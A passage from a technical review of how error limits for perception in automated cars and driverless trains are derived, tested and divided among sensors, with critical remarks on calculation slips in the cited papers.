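The paper contains a few slips that don't change this result. Oboril and colleagues once give the combined factor as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed band alone, but they calculate their limits with 0.199. They also write that 10% to 15% of situations are dangerous, although their table gives 11.5% to 30.8%. They describe highD as 150 hours of recordings, but its creators, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, report 16.5 hours in *The highD Dataset* (2018). Those recordings cover 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 kilometres at six locations.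 The dataset's small size does matter, because Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds changed considerably with every recording they added, and concluded that highD does not represent German motorway driving well enough.

The limit on misses is only five times looser than the limit on crashes. By the rule of three (3/p), an engineer would need 600,000 hours of driving without a severe miss to support the miss limit with 95% confidence, compared with three million hours without a crash to support the crash limit directly.

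### Testing a detector against the limit

Oboril and colleagues then ran the calculation in the other direction, from a real detector to a crash rate. They tested PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in LiDAR data, on 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The recordings don't come from motorways, because no public set of motorway sensor data was large enough.

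The detector missed around 10% of objects, but most of these misses were harmless. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each miss by how hard the car would have to brake because of it. Oboril and colleagues instead use a yes-or-no test, in which a miss counts if the real distance is shorter than the safe following distance and the resulting collision could cause severe injuries. Because the recordings lack detailed speeds, the team assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead is stationary and the car is driving at the speed limit.

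Only 17 of the 25,200 frames contained such a miss, a rate of 12.1 per hour. Oboril and colleagues print this as "12.1 errors/second", which is impossible at five frames per second, but they use the correct value in their final estimate of a severe crash about every 25 minutes. The detector's miss rate is 2.4 million times too high to meet the target of one crash in 10⁶ hours, and about 300,000 times too high to match human drivers.

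The 17 frames belong to three events, in which the detector lost a vehicle for 1.1 seconds on average. Counting events gives 2.1 misses per hour and a crash every 2.3 hours, which is still 430,000 times over the limit. With so few events, the true rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.3 per hour), but even the low end is far above the target.

As with pedestrians, events are a better unit than frames. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that one 500-frame miss and 100 five-frame misses produce the same error rate in their model. An engineer who adopts the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore also has to state how long a miss must last before it counts.

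Oboril and colleagues chose PointPillars, an academic detector that uses a single sensor, to show how the calculation works. They expect a commercial system with several cameras, radars and LiDARs to do much better.

### What the limit leaves out

The model has a second term for errors that make a scene look more dangerous than it is, such as detecting a vehicle that doesn't exist. Oboril and colleagues drop this term for the motorway. They calculate that if a false alarm makes the car brake hard for one second at 130 km/h, a severe rear-end collision follows only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. Dropping the term is reasonable for short false alarms but not for persistent ones. By contrast, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes an emergency-braking example in ISO 21448 that starts from unintended braking after a false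 alarm and the rear-end collisions that can result.

They also leave out planning mistakes. They assume that the car follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the distance a car must keep to be able to stop in time, and that RSS prevents these mistakes as long as perception is correct.

The derivation skips the step in which engineers reserve a share of the crash target for perception, so one kind of error in one kind of situation uses up the whole target. The German baseline counts every severe motorway crash, including those during lane changes, while the model covers only running into the vehicle ahead. If engineers reserved a tenth of the target for missed vehicles ahead, the limit would fall from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

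### Dividing up the accepted accidents

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to set and divide the top figure. The norm lists consequence classes, such as light, severe and fatal injuries, with a maximum frequency for each. It can also include events without injuries, such as dented bodywork or a frightened pedestrian, which people will accept more often.

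The engineers then sort all conceivable accidents into incident types that don't overlap and leave nothing out, for example "collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h". Each type gets its own maximum frequency, which becomes a safety goal for the car. One type can contribute to several classes. In an invented example, 70% of these slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. For each consequence class, the contributions of all incident types must add up to less than the class's limit:

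Σₖ (frequency of incident type k × share of its incidents with this consequence) < limit for the class

If the sum is too high, the engineers must tighten the limit for at least one incident type. Limits that give an acceptable sum can still be unfair. Warg and colleagues warn that a car could meet its overall limit for deaths even if all the victims were children, and that hardly anyone would accept this.

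If the classification is complete, the method ensures that no accident is missing from the budget, but it does not determine how many accidents are acceptable. Warg and colleagues leave those limits to society, customers and the state of the art, and stress that all their numbers are made up. Oboril and colleagues' comparison with human drivers could supply the limits, but it gives one figure for severe and fatal injuries combined, which would first have to be split.

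As with the shuttle bus, engineers need the frequency of dangerous encounters to turn the norm into a requirement on the car. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does this for pedestrians and obtains the highest acceptable probability of a collision per encounter. But Warg and colleagues point out that the number of encounters depends on how the car drives, since a car that slows down early or keeps a larger distance gets into fewer dangerous situations.

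### ISCaP: one branch for every way to crash

Oboril and colleagues' formula covers one kind of error in one situation. Salay and colleagues offer a template for all kinds of errors and situations, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It is built from hazardous misperception patterns, each of which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. In one such pattern, a car waiting to turn left fails to detect an oncoming car for long enough that it starts the turn.

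For each pattern, the crash probability is a product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error sequence, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

The probabilities of all patterns, plus a remainder for unforeseen crashes, must add up to less than the accepted total. Salay and colleagues mention that the remainder could be based on a US list of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves 0.6%.

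Only the middle factor depends directly on the detector. Salay and colleagues split it by conditions that affect perception but not the car's movements, such as rain, lighting or the colour of the vehicle ahead. They multiply each condition's probability in the scenario by the probability of the error sequence under that condition, then add up the products. Finally, they calculate the probability of the sequence from the miss rate in single frames, which an ordinary test can measure.

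They tried this on one pattern, a stopped car ahead, with PointPillars as the detector. The setting is a small German city in clear summer weather with a top speed of 40 km/h. As in the earlier tracker example, the tracker bridges nine misses and five more lead to a crash, so the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during an approach of up to 55 frames. Salay and colleagues separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others:

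| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a 99% confidence margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Highest plausible share of all scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by the shares gives 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres and a crash whenever the error sequence occurs, and derive an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability per frame. At ten frames per second, this amounts to one crash every 126 hours, about 8,000 times the rate that Oboril and colleagues set as a target.

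Most of that bound reflects a lack of data. Crowded scenes account for 89% of it because 67 frames leave a wide margin, even though the detector's miss rate was slightly lower in them than elsewhere. If Salay and colleagues had tested as many crowded frames as other ones and found the same 4.5% miss rate, the bound would have been about one crash in 1,100 hours. Using the measured rates without any margin gives one in roughly 21,000 hours. The template therefore shows the engineers where more testing would help most.

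All of these figures depend on the assumption that the detector's misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. Suppose it misses one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame. With 80 approaches per hour, the car relying on the detector would crash every 12.5 hours on average, ten times as often as the upper bound allows. A test of 1,546 frames could easily contain no such unusual car.

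### How harmless situations hide errors

Four fifths of the errors in Oboril and colleagues' model have no consequences because they happen in harmless situations. Safety engineers call this masking. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues at City, University of London and Intel studied it in more detail in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022).

Their model counts hazards instead of time. In the highD recordings between 100 and 130 km/h, a new hazard arises on average 18 seconds after the last one ended and lasts about four seconds. Hazards therefore arise about 160 times per hour and take up 19% of the driving time, close to Oboril and colleagues' 17.6% for the same speeds. When a hazard arises, the car either recognises it at once or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may disappear by itself, be noticed late, or lead to an accident.

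If the perception system misses one hazard in 10,000, the model gives an almost 2% probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving. If it misses five in 10,000, the probability is 8%. Popov and colleagues conclude that perception needs to be very reliable, but can be allowed to fail more often than the car is allowed to crash.

How much more often depends on their assumption, made without data, that only one or two in 10,000 late detections end in an accident. For the same target of one crash in 10⁶ hours, with 160 hazards per hour, the crash probability per hazard may be at most 6 × 10⁻⁹. If one late detection in 10,000 ends in a crash, the system may overlook one hazard in 16,000. If every late detection does, as in Oboril and colleagues' model, it may overlook only one in 160 million.

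The true value probably lies between these extremes, because many hazards in highD are cars approaching a slower vehicle with seconds to spare. In more urgent situations, late detection leads to a crash far more often than once in 10,000 times. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports motorway runs in which the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

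Popov and colleagues also found that it made no visible difference whether the car overlooked a hazard for an average of 0.8 or 3.2 seconds. This contradicts the braking calculations for pedestrians, where a one-second delay can be fatal. The model fixes the probability of an accident separately and doesn't raise it when the delay grows, so the result doesn't justify leaving duration out of an error limit.

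The model's results cast doubt on the decision to ignore planning errors. Even if perception is perfect, a response that fails once in a million hazards leads to an accident within 9,100 hours with a probability of more than 80%. In the model, every such failure ends in an accident.

In a follow-up, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) use recordings of human drivers at up to 80 km/h and distinguish between fast and slow driving, and between intersections and the stretches between them. If the miss probability is the same everywhere, most serious accidents happen in fast driving between intersections, so they recommend improving perception there first, then at intersections taken at speed. A single limit for all conditions would use the effort less efficiently.

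### Adding position, speed and distance

Errors other than missed vehicles also matter in car-following. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise Oboril and colleagues for considering only missed vehicles, and derive limits on accuracy as well. "SOTIF" stands for safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448.

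Their example is a car travelling at 130 km/h behind another at 80 km/h. RSS requires it to keep a distance of 109.4 metres. If the vehicle ahead is x metres closer than the perception system reports and brakes to a stop, the following car is x metres short of the distance it needs to stop. Braking at 6 m/s², it hits the other car at √(12x) metres per second. Yu and colleagues accept a collision at up to 50 km/h, which gives a limit of 17 metres on the distance error. An error in the measured speed has a similar effect, because the car then calculates the wrong safe distance. They find that the speed may be off by about 10 km/h before this distance is wrong by more than 17 metres.

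The 17-metre limit depends heavily on which collisions are acceptable. Oboril and colleagues class any collision above 30 km/h as severe. With that threshold, the same formula gives a limit of only 5.8 metres. If no collision is acceptable, the limit is zero, because the RSS distance includes no margin for perception errors.

Yu and colleagues start from a target of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, based on US accident rates, and set a separate limit on missed vehicles for each distance range. A one-second miss is much more likely to cause a collision at short range, so the limits are strictest there. The researchers allow 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour within 25 metres and 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ between 25 and 50 metres, but 1.6 × 10⁻³ between 175 and 200 metres, about 300 times as many. Many combinations of limits would meet the target, and they chose the one that requires the fewest test kilometres. The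 resulting limits suit real sensors, which detect distant objects less reliably.

### Dividing a limit between camera and LiDAR

The team working on the camera needs a limit for its own detector as well as one for the whole perception system. Yu and colleagues divide the system's limit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint profit. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which the profit rises when that player joins, averaged over all the groups that the others could already have formed.

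The players here are six properties of the detectors that feed a tracker: the box accuracy, miss rate and false-alarm rate of the camera detector, and the same three for the LiDAR detector. Yu and colleagues varied these properties by mixing correct answers into the detectors' outputs, and recorded how often the tracker then missed an object. They fitted a linear formula to the results and used it to calculate the Shapley values. The accuracy of the LiDAR boxes had the largest influence on the tracker's misses, about twice that of the LiDAR miss rate and 16 times that of the camera miss rate.

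They then searched for the least demanding combination of detector error rates that would keep the tracker's miss rate below 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, their limit for 25 to 50 metres. The solution requires a miss rate of at most 3.5% from the LiDAR detector and 9.7% from the camera detector. The false-alarm rates may be as high as 68% and 74%, respectively, because false alarms hardly affect the tracker's misses. Those rates would be too high for a car that also had to avoid braking for no reason.

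The final check does not support the method. Yu and colleagues report that the tracker missed 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ of the frames and state that this meets the limit, but it is 24 times the limit. Their raw counts, 89 missed frames in 1,000 runs of 5,793 frames each, give 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still above the limit. The limit is also per hour, while both results are per frame. At ten frames per second, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per frame means about one missed frame every two hours.

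A linear formula is poorly suited to this task anyway. The tracker's original miss rate was 4.8%, and the formula would have to stay accurate to a few millionths after that rate was cut by a factor of 8,000. Shapley values can show which component deserves the most work, but they don't prove that the whole system meets a limit this strict. Yu and colleagues also note that common factors might cause the camera and the LiDAR to fail together, a problem that becomes central for trains with several sensors.

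### When errors and dangerous situations coincide

Oboril and colleagues multiply the error rate by the probability of a dangerous situation, which is correct only if the two are independent. They state that the two can be treated as independent but do not test this. Heavy rain is an obvious counterexample, since it scatters the LiDAR's laser pulses and lengthens braking distances. Low sun can blind both a camera and the driver ahead, who then brakes suddenly.

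Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and in rain the detector misses ten times as many vehicles and dangerous situations are twice as common. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average probability of a dangerous situation then underestimates the crash rate by a little over a quarter. This error is modest, and the model limits how large it can get. Even if every miss happened in a dangerous situation, there would be at most 1 / 0.199, or about five, times as many crashes as calculated. An engineer who doubts that misses and dangerous situations are independent can drop the factor of 0.199 and use 10⁻⁶ misses per hour as the limit instead of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

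There is some reason to do so, because a detector can only miss a vehicle that is there. If the road ahead is empty half the time, all the misses and all the dangerous situations fall into the other half, and the chance that they coincide is 40% rather than 20%. Distance has the opposite effect, since detectors miss nearby vehicles less often than distant ones. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

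Dependence can cause larger errors in models that rely more on masking. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues assume that a late detection is harmless in 9,999 of 10,000 cases. They acknowledge that the hazards a car misses may differ from the others, and that hazardous surroundings may be especially hard to perceive. If the hazards that are hard to see are also hard to escape, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 10,000.

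The factor of five also applies only if the engineers measured the average error rate in the right mix of conditions. Suppose they tested only in good light, and the detector misses vehicles 1,000 times as often in glare, which occurs 1% of the time. The true average is then 11 times the measured rate, and no assumption about traffic can correct for this difference.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) propose a formula that avoids the assumption in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. They criticise an example in ISO 21448 that, like Oboril and colleagues' model, multiplies a rate of dangerous behaviour by probabilities taken from traffic data. Their own calculation begins with the triggering condition T, such as rain. It continues with the dangerous behaviour B, the hazardous event E and the harm H, and makes each probability depend on everything before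 it:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The sum covers all known combinations of condition, behaviour and event. Engineers therefore need, for example, the miss rate in rain and the probability of danger after a miss in rain. They can obtain these figures only by testing each condition separately.

Putze and colleagues also object to treating the traffic probabilities as independent of the car. A system approved only for traffic jams will have a truck in front of it more often than one that drives everywhere. The same objection applies to the factor of 0.199, which describes how closely people follow each other on German motorways. An automated car that kept longer gaps would spend less time in dangerous situations and could tolerate more misses. Its engineers would therefore have to recalculate the limit whenever they changed how it drives.

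## Obstacle detection on driverless trains

Driverless metros have carried passengers for decades, but they run on closed tracks, where fences, tunnels and platform doors keep obstacles away. On an open line, a driverless train has to detect people, fallen trees and stranded cars itself, early enough to stop. If it brakes at 0.7 m/s², it needs about 550 metres to stop from 100 km/h, eleven times the distance at which Gauerhof and colleagues wanted their car to detect a pedestrian.

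The main hazard is that the obstacle detector reports "no obstacle" when there is one. Researchers largely agree on this, but the error limits they have proposed differ by a factor of several thousand.

### Three ways to arrive at a limit

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) sets a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. This rate is the upper limit of the range for safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3). Railway engineers use these levels to grade safety functions, from SIL 1 (between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour) to SIL 4 (between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸).

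Gleirscher and colleagues take the SIL 3 figure from an earlier risk analysis. They consider it strict enough because a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. This is true of the people on board, but a person on the track is in the same danger from either train. They also cite ATO-Risk, a German research project on acceptable risks in automated rail traffic, which treated SIL 3 as the strictest level necessary. Thomas and Conrad (2025) write in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that the levels from this work start at SIL 1 and reach SIL 3 only in exceptional cases.

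The German project safe.trAIn, which worked on driverless regional trains, set its error limit per obstacle. Zeller (2025) explains in *safe.trAIn* that the train should be "overall as good as driver" and that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, so a probability of failure on demand is a better measure than an hourly rate. The project set the limit for this probability at about 1%, so the detector must find 99% of the obstacles in a set of test scenarios. The limit applies to people on the track and to heavy obstacles, such as trees, rocks and cars, that could injure passengers.

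Zeller cites ATO-Risk and "further analysis" as the basis for the 1% but does not show a calculation. He presents the figure as the result of a comparison with the driver, whereas Thomas and Conrad describe it as the result of an explicit risk estimate. An approval authority would want to know which method was used, because the two need different evidence.

A third option is to measure how well drivers perform and require the same of the machine. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that EU law allows this if the new system's functions and interfaces are similar to the old one's. Specialists regard a colour camera as similar enough to the human eye. A train that relies on LiDAR would presumably need another reference system or an explicit risk estimate. Both cases first require measuring driver performance.

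### How many collisions drivers avoid

Railways record the obstacles their trains hit, but seldom those that drivers stopped for in time. In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) inferred these missing cases by comparing collisions under different conditions. They assumed that obstacles are equally common in all conditions, and that drivers can never stop in time at night or in a curve, so every obstacle in those conditions leads to a collision. Under these assumptions, if trains hit fewer obstacles by day on straight track, the difference is due to drivers stopping in time.

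A European railway operator gave them its records of 921 accidents in one region between January 2022 and January 2024, of which 611 had a usable location. Trains ran by day on straight track 41.55% of the time, but only 33.72% of the accidents happened there. The share of collisions that drivers avoided in good visibility is therefore

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) = 28%,

with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. Over all conditions, the share is 12%.

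The interval covers only sampling error, and the assumptions could shift the result in either direction. Lahneche and colleagues separate curves from straight track at a radius of 10 kilometres. On a curve of that radius, a driver's line of sight to a point one kilometre ahead stays within 12.5 metres of the track, so the driver can see an obstacle there on open land. If drivers avoid 20% of the collisions that the method treats as unavoidable, the figure for good visibility rises from 28% to 43%.

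However, wild animals are among the three most frequent categories in the records. If they are on the track more often in the dark, the method counts collisions that would never have happened as ones that drivers prevented. The records also include stones thrown at trains, which no driver can avoid by braking.

The 43% is plausible given the distances at which drivers notice things, though even that figure may seem low. Tagiew and Balaji collected results from several countries, including German field tests in which drivers detected a person by day at a median distance of 240 metres, or 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night the median was less than 60 metres, with or without the jacket. With braking at 0.7 m/s² and no reaction time, a train can stop within 240 metres from 66 km/h and within 60 metres from 33 km/h.

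### Converting between the limits

As with the shuttle bus, the number of obstacles links an hourly limit to a limit per obstacle:

misses per hour = obstacles per hour × probability of missing an obstacle

Gleirscher and colleagues assume two obstacles a day, or 0.083 per hour. Their figure includes occasions when the camera images are too poor to use, and they give no source for it.

The accident records allow a rough check on the figure of two obstacles a day. Lahneche and colleagues estimate that their region has about 700 train trips a day and assume that each lasts 1.5 hours, which comes to 800,000 hours of running over 25 months. If drivers avoided 12% of collisions, the trains encountered about 1,040 obstacles, or one every 765 hours. That is 1/64 of the rate of two a day.

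| Limit or reference | At two obstacles a day | At one obstacle in 765 hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 3: 10⁻⁷ misses per hour | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per obstacle | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ per obstacle |
| safe.trAIn: 1% of obstacles missed | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Assumed human error: 10⁻³ per hour | 1.2% of obstacles | 77% of obstacles |
| Drivers in good visibility: 72% of obstacles hit | 6.0 × 10⁻² per hour | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |

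The third row is a general assumption about human reliability that Thomas and Conrad mention and call simplistic.

If a train meets two obstacles a day, the SIL 3 limit allows a detector to miss one obstacle in 830,000, which is about 8,300 times stricter than the 1% limit. With the obstacle frequency from the accident records, the SIL 3 limit is 130 times stricter, and the 1% limit comes close to SIL 1, the mildest level in the ATO-Risk range. The two limits would be equal if a train met one obstacle in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of non-stop running. Much of the difference between them therefore comes from the assumed obstacle frequency.

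Nobody knows this frequency well. The accident records leave out people who stepped off the track before the train arrived, even though a driverless train should have braked for them too. The records also include animals and thrown stones, which safe.trAIn's limit does not cover. An operator would have to count obstacles on its own line, and count again if it moved the train to a line with more level crossings or trespassers.

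### Missing an obstacle and seeing it too late

The last row of the table covers collisions, while the first two limits apply to missed obstacles. If a driver sees someone at 240 metres but cannot stop in time, that is a collision but not a missed obstacle. This is why safe.trAIn can set a miss rate limit of 1% and describe it as equal to a driver's, although drivers fail to prevent most collisions.

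Neither the 1% limit nor the 10⁻⁷ limit specifies the distance at which the system must detect an obstacle. A detector that reported every obstacle, but only at 60 metres, would satisfy both limits, yet a train travelling at 100 km/h would still hit the obstacle at 94 km/h. To connect the limits with collisions, engineers would have to count an obstacle as missed unless the system reports it in time for the train to stop.

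Onboard sensors may not be able to meet this stricter definition on a fast train, because the track ahead curves out of sight. If so, the railway has to run trains more slowly, fence the line or accept some collisions, as it does with human drivers. Lahneche and colleagues recommend detecting obstacles at least as far away as a driver can, so that any collision happens at a lower speed. They also want a highly reliable way to detect that a collision has occurred.

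### What each limit costs in test data

By the zero-failure rule, engineers can support the 1% limit if the system detects about 300 independent obstacles without a miss. Supporting the SIL 3 limit the same way takes 2.5 million obstacles if two appear each day, or 39,000 if one appears every 765 hours.

Waiting for obstacles in normal service is slow. In the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied, all the trains together would encounter 300 obstacles in about seven months. For SIL 3, they would have to run for 30 million hours without a miss, which would take 78 years, whatever the obstacle frequency. Engineers can place 300 dummies and tree trunks on a test track, but hardly 39,000, and certainly not 2.5 million. They would also be choosing which kinds of obstacle the detector encounters, so the test would provide little evidence about kinds that nobody thought of.

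A detector that passes a test at 95% confidence can still have a much greater than 5% chance of exceeding its error limit. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) illustrate this for car sensors in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate systems meet the target, and half of those pass the test. The other 80 fall just short of the target, and 5% of them pass by luck. Of the 14 systems that reach the market, four (29%) then fall short of the target. Berk and colleagues therefore recommend Bayesian statistics, in which engineers state their beliefs about the error rate before the test and then update them with the results.

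### Six channels that each miss 4%

Gleirscher and colleagues doubted that any image classifier available in 2023 missed fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they calculated with 4%. That is far too many for SIL 3, so they combined several classifiers:

1. One channel, consisting of a camera and the software that evaluates its images, misses 4% of obstacles.
2. Two channels form a module. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, so it misses one only if both do. If they fail independently, this happens with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%.
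3. With two obstacles a day, one module misses 0.083 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ obstacles per hour, more than 1,000 times the SIL 3 limit.
4. Three modules work side by side, each with different software and training. The train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear, so it overlooks an obstacle only if all three modules miss it: 0.083 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

In the third step, Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly the value for one obstacle a day. This mistake does not affect their final result, and they later state that a module fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which fits the corrected figure.

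The model also included faults in the cameras, the data links and the voter, the component that compares the channels' results. These faults had little effect on a module's failure probability, which was approximately the product of the two miss rates.

The final rate is about 290 times lower than the target. Two modules would not have been enough, since they would miss 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ obstacles per hour. With three, the train would still meet SIL 3 even if each channel missed 10% of obstacles. That is a high miss rate for a detector, so nearly all the safety in this design depends on the assumption that the channels fail independently.

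Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so the design also increases unnecessary braking, which Gleirscher and colleagues leave out of the calculation. If each channel reports a non-existent obstacle once in 100 hours, the train brakes unnecessarily about every 17 hours. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for driverless trains.

### When all the channels miss the same obstacle

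Suppose that 1% of a module's failures have a cause that affects the other two modules as well. The train then overlooks

0.01 × 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶

obstacles per hour because of common causes alone. This is 13 times the SIL 3 limit and almost 4,000 times the rate calculated for independent modules. A fourth or fifth module of the same kind would not help if the common cause affected it too.

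To meet SIL 3, at most one module failure in about 1,300 may have a common cause. Engineers could test this by collecting module failures and checking whether the other modules failed at the same time. They would need about 4,000 failures, none of them shared, for 95% confidence. Since a module misses only 0.16% of obstacles, collecting 4,000 failures takes 2.5 million obstacles, as many as testing the complete system. So although redundancy makes the train safer, it does not reduce the testing needed to confirm the SIL 3 limit.

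The other limits allow more shared failures. At a rate of one obstacle every 765 hours, nearly 5% of module failures could have a common cause before the train exceeded 10⁻⁷ per hour. For the 1% limit, a single module would be enough, even if a fifth of the obstacles missed by each channel were also missed by the other.

Gleirscher and colleagues consider common causes that could make several channels fail together. They expect the system to recognise fog, snow and sandstorms, because the images then contain no discernible shapes or look like white noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, and the train makes an emergency stop. Less obvious common causes remain, such as low sun, a dark object in the shadow of a bridge, or a kind of obstacle missing from all the training data.

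To find unknown kinds of obstacle, the team proposes a statistical search. Engineers first analyse the network to divide all the images it classifies as obstacles into groups whose members it treats alike. They then draw random obstacle images until every group has appeared at least once, and repeat this many times. Any kind of obstacle that fits none of the groups should eventually turn up. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to also give an upper confidence limit for the remaining error.

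Rare kinds of obstacle require many images, no matter how clever the grouping is. By the zero-failure rule, a kind that accounts for one obstacle in a million requires about three million images.

### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a test to show that the two channels in a module fail independently. Both channels process the same images, and for each image an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's result. A chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two variables are related, then compares the two sets of pixels. If it finds a relation, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

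The test compares the pixels the channels rely on, but the calculation requires that the channels miss different obstacles. One channel might recognise cars by their wheels and the other by their roofs, and both might still miss a grey car at dusk. The test can also find a relationship between two good detectors whose rare mistakes are unrelated, because both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle.

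Counting joint misses would be more direct. If two independent channels each miss 4% of obstacles, they should both miss about 16 of the same 10,000. If they both miss the same 100, they are not independent.

Gleirscher and colleagues describe their independence test only for the two channels within a module, where dependence adds less risk. If 10% of channel misses in each module have a common cause but the three modules remain independent, the train still overlooks only 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ obstacles per hour. Dependence between modules matters more, and the team infers that the modules are independent because their software and training differ.

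Different software is weak evidence of this. Developers may train all the networks on the same public images, and all six channels use cameras, which need light and contrast. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and LiDAR to reduce the risk further. The safe.trAIn project planned to mix sensors from the start. Zeller describes two detectors that use LiDAR, one with AI and one without, and a third that finds people and large objects in camera images. But thick fog can make both cameras and LiDAR fail, as in the shuttle example.

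Berk and colleagues studied dependent errors in road sensors such as LiDAR and radar, and distinguished the causes by duration. A poorly reflecting object, a gust of rain or low sun can disturb a sensor for a few seconds and cause clusters of errors, like the missed frames in pedestrian detection. General weather conditions change the error rate for minutes or hours.

They also modelled several redundant sensors that decide by majority. They conclude that road tests can demonstrate the reliability of such a system if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. Even a little dependence can greatly increase the error rate. If three sensors each make an error in one of 1,000 measurements, the majority is wrong three times in a million when the errors are independent, but 13 times in a million when 1% of them affect all three sensors at once.

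Railway standards also make approval difficult. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, but a network that never recognises a certain kind of obstacle has a systematic fault. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose certifying the obstacle detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, and the rest of the train under the usual railway standards. Peleska and colleagues think that freight trains and metros could be approved this way. They consider approval infeasible for high-speed passenger trains because existing obstacle detectors are not reliable enough above 120 km/h.

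### Measuring drivers in a simulator

If the driver is the reference, the estimate from accident records needs support from direct measurements of driver performance. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 such measurements in 2025, from experiments with 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside the track about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The researchers recorded the reaction time and the remaining distance to the cube at 40, 100 and 160 km/h.

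Setting a limit per obstacle requires knowing how many cubes the drivers overlooked, but neither the project report nor the cleaned data give this number. Tagiew and Balaji note that the probability of overlooking a cube is obviously not zero, and suggest calculating it from the raw data or running more experiments.

Even with that number, the simulator would probably overstate how well drivers detect obstacles. The drivers in the experiment knew that cubes would appear, and on some routes they passed eight in half an hour. On real tracks, if the estimate from the accident records is right, a driver meets one obstacle in several months of work. Boredom doesn't affect a machine, so a fair comparison would have to include drivers' lapses of attention on uneventful days, which are hard to reproduce in a half-hour experiment.

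### What safe.trAIn and R2DATO have delivered

safe.trAIn ended in March 2025. Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in *Safe.trAIn*, report that it produced a safety architecture, a virtual test field and two project-specific standards. Neither Zeller nor Zeller and Schnitzer give a measured miss rate to compare with the 1% limit.

Zeller and Schnitzer list what the project could not demonstrate, starting with the claim that simulated images are close enough to real ones. This matters a great deal because real test cases are so rare that a simulator is the obvious place to find 300 obstacles. The project also could not show that the detector works reliably in corner cases (rare and difficult situations), because nobody has a dependable method for finding them all. Several channels are most likely to fail together in these cases.

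The project also did not address how to deal with the network's uncertainty about its results. Methods exist for detecting when conditions on the line drift away from the training data, but the team had not yet applied them to its train.

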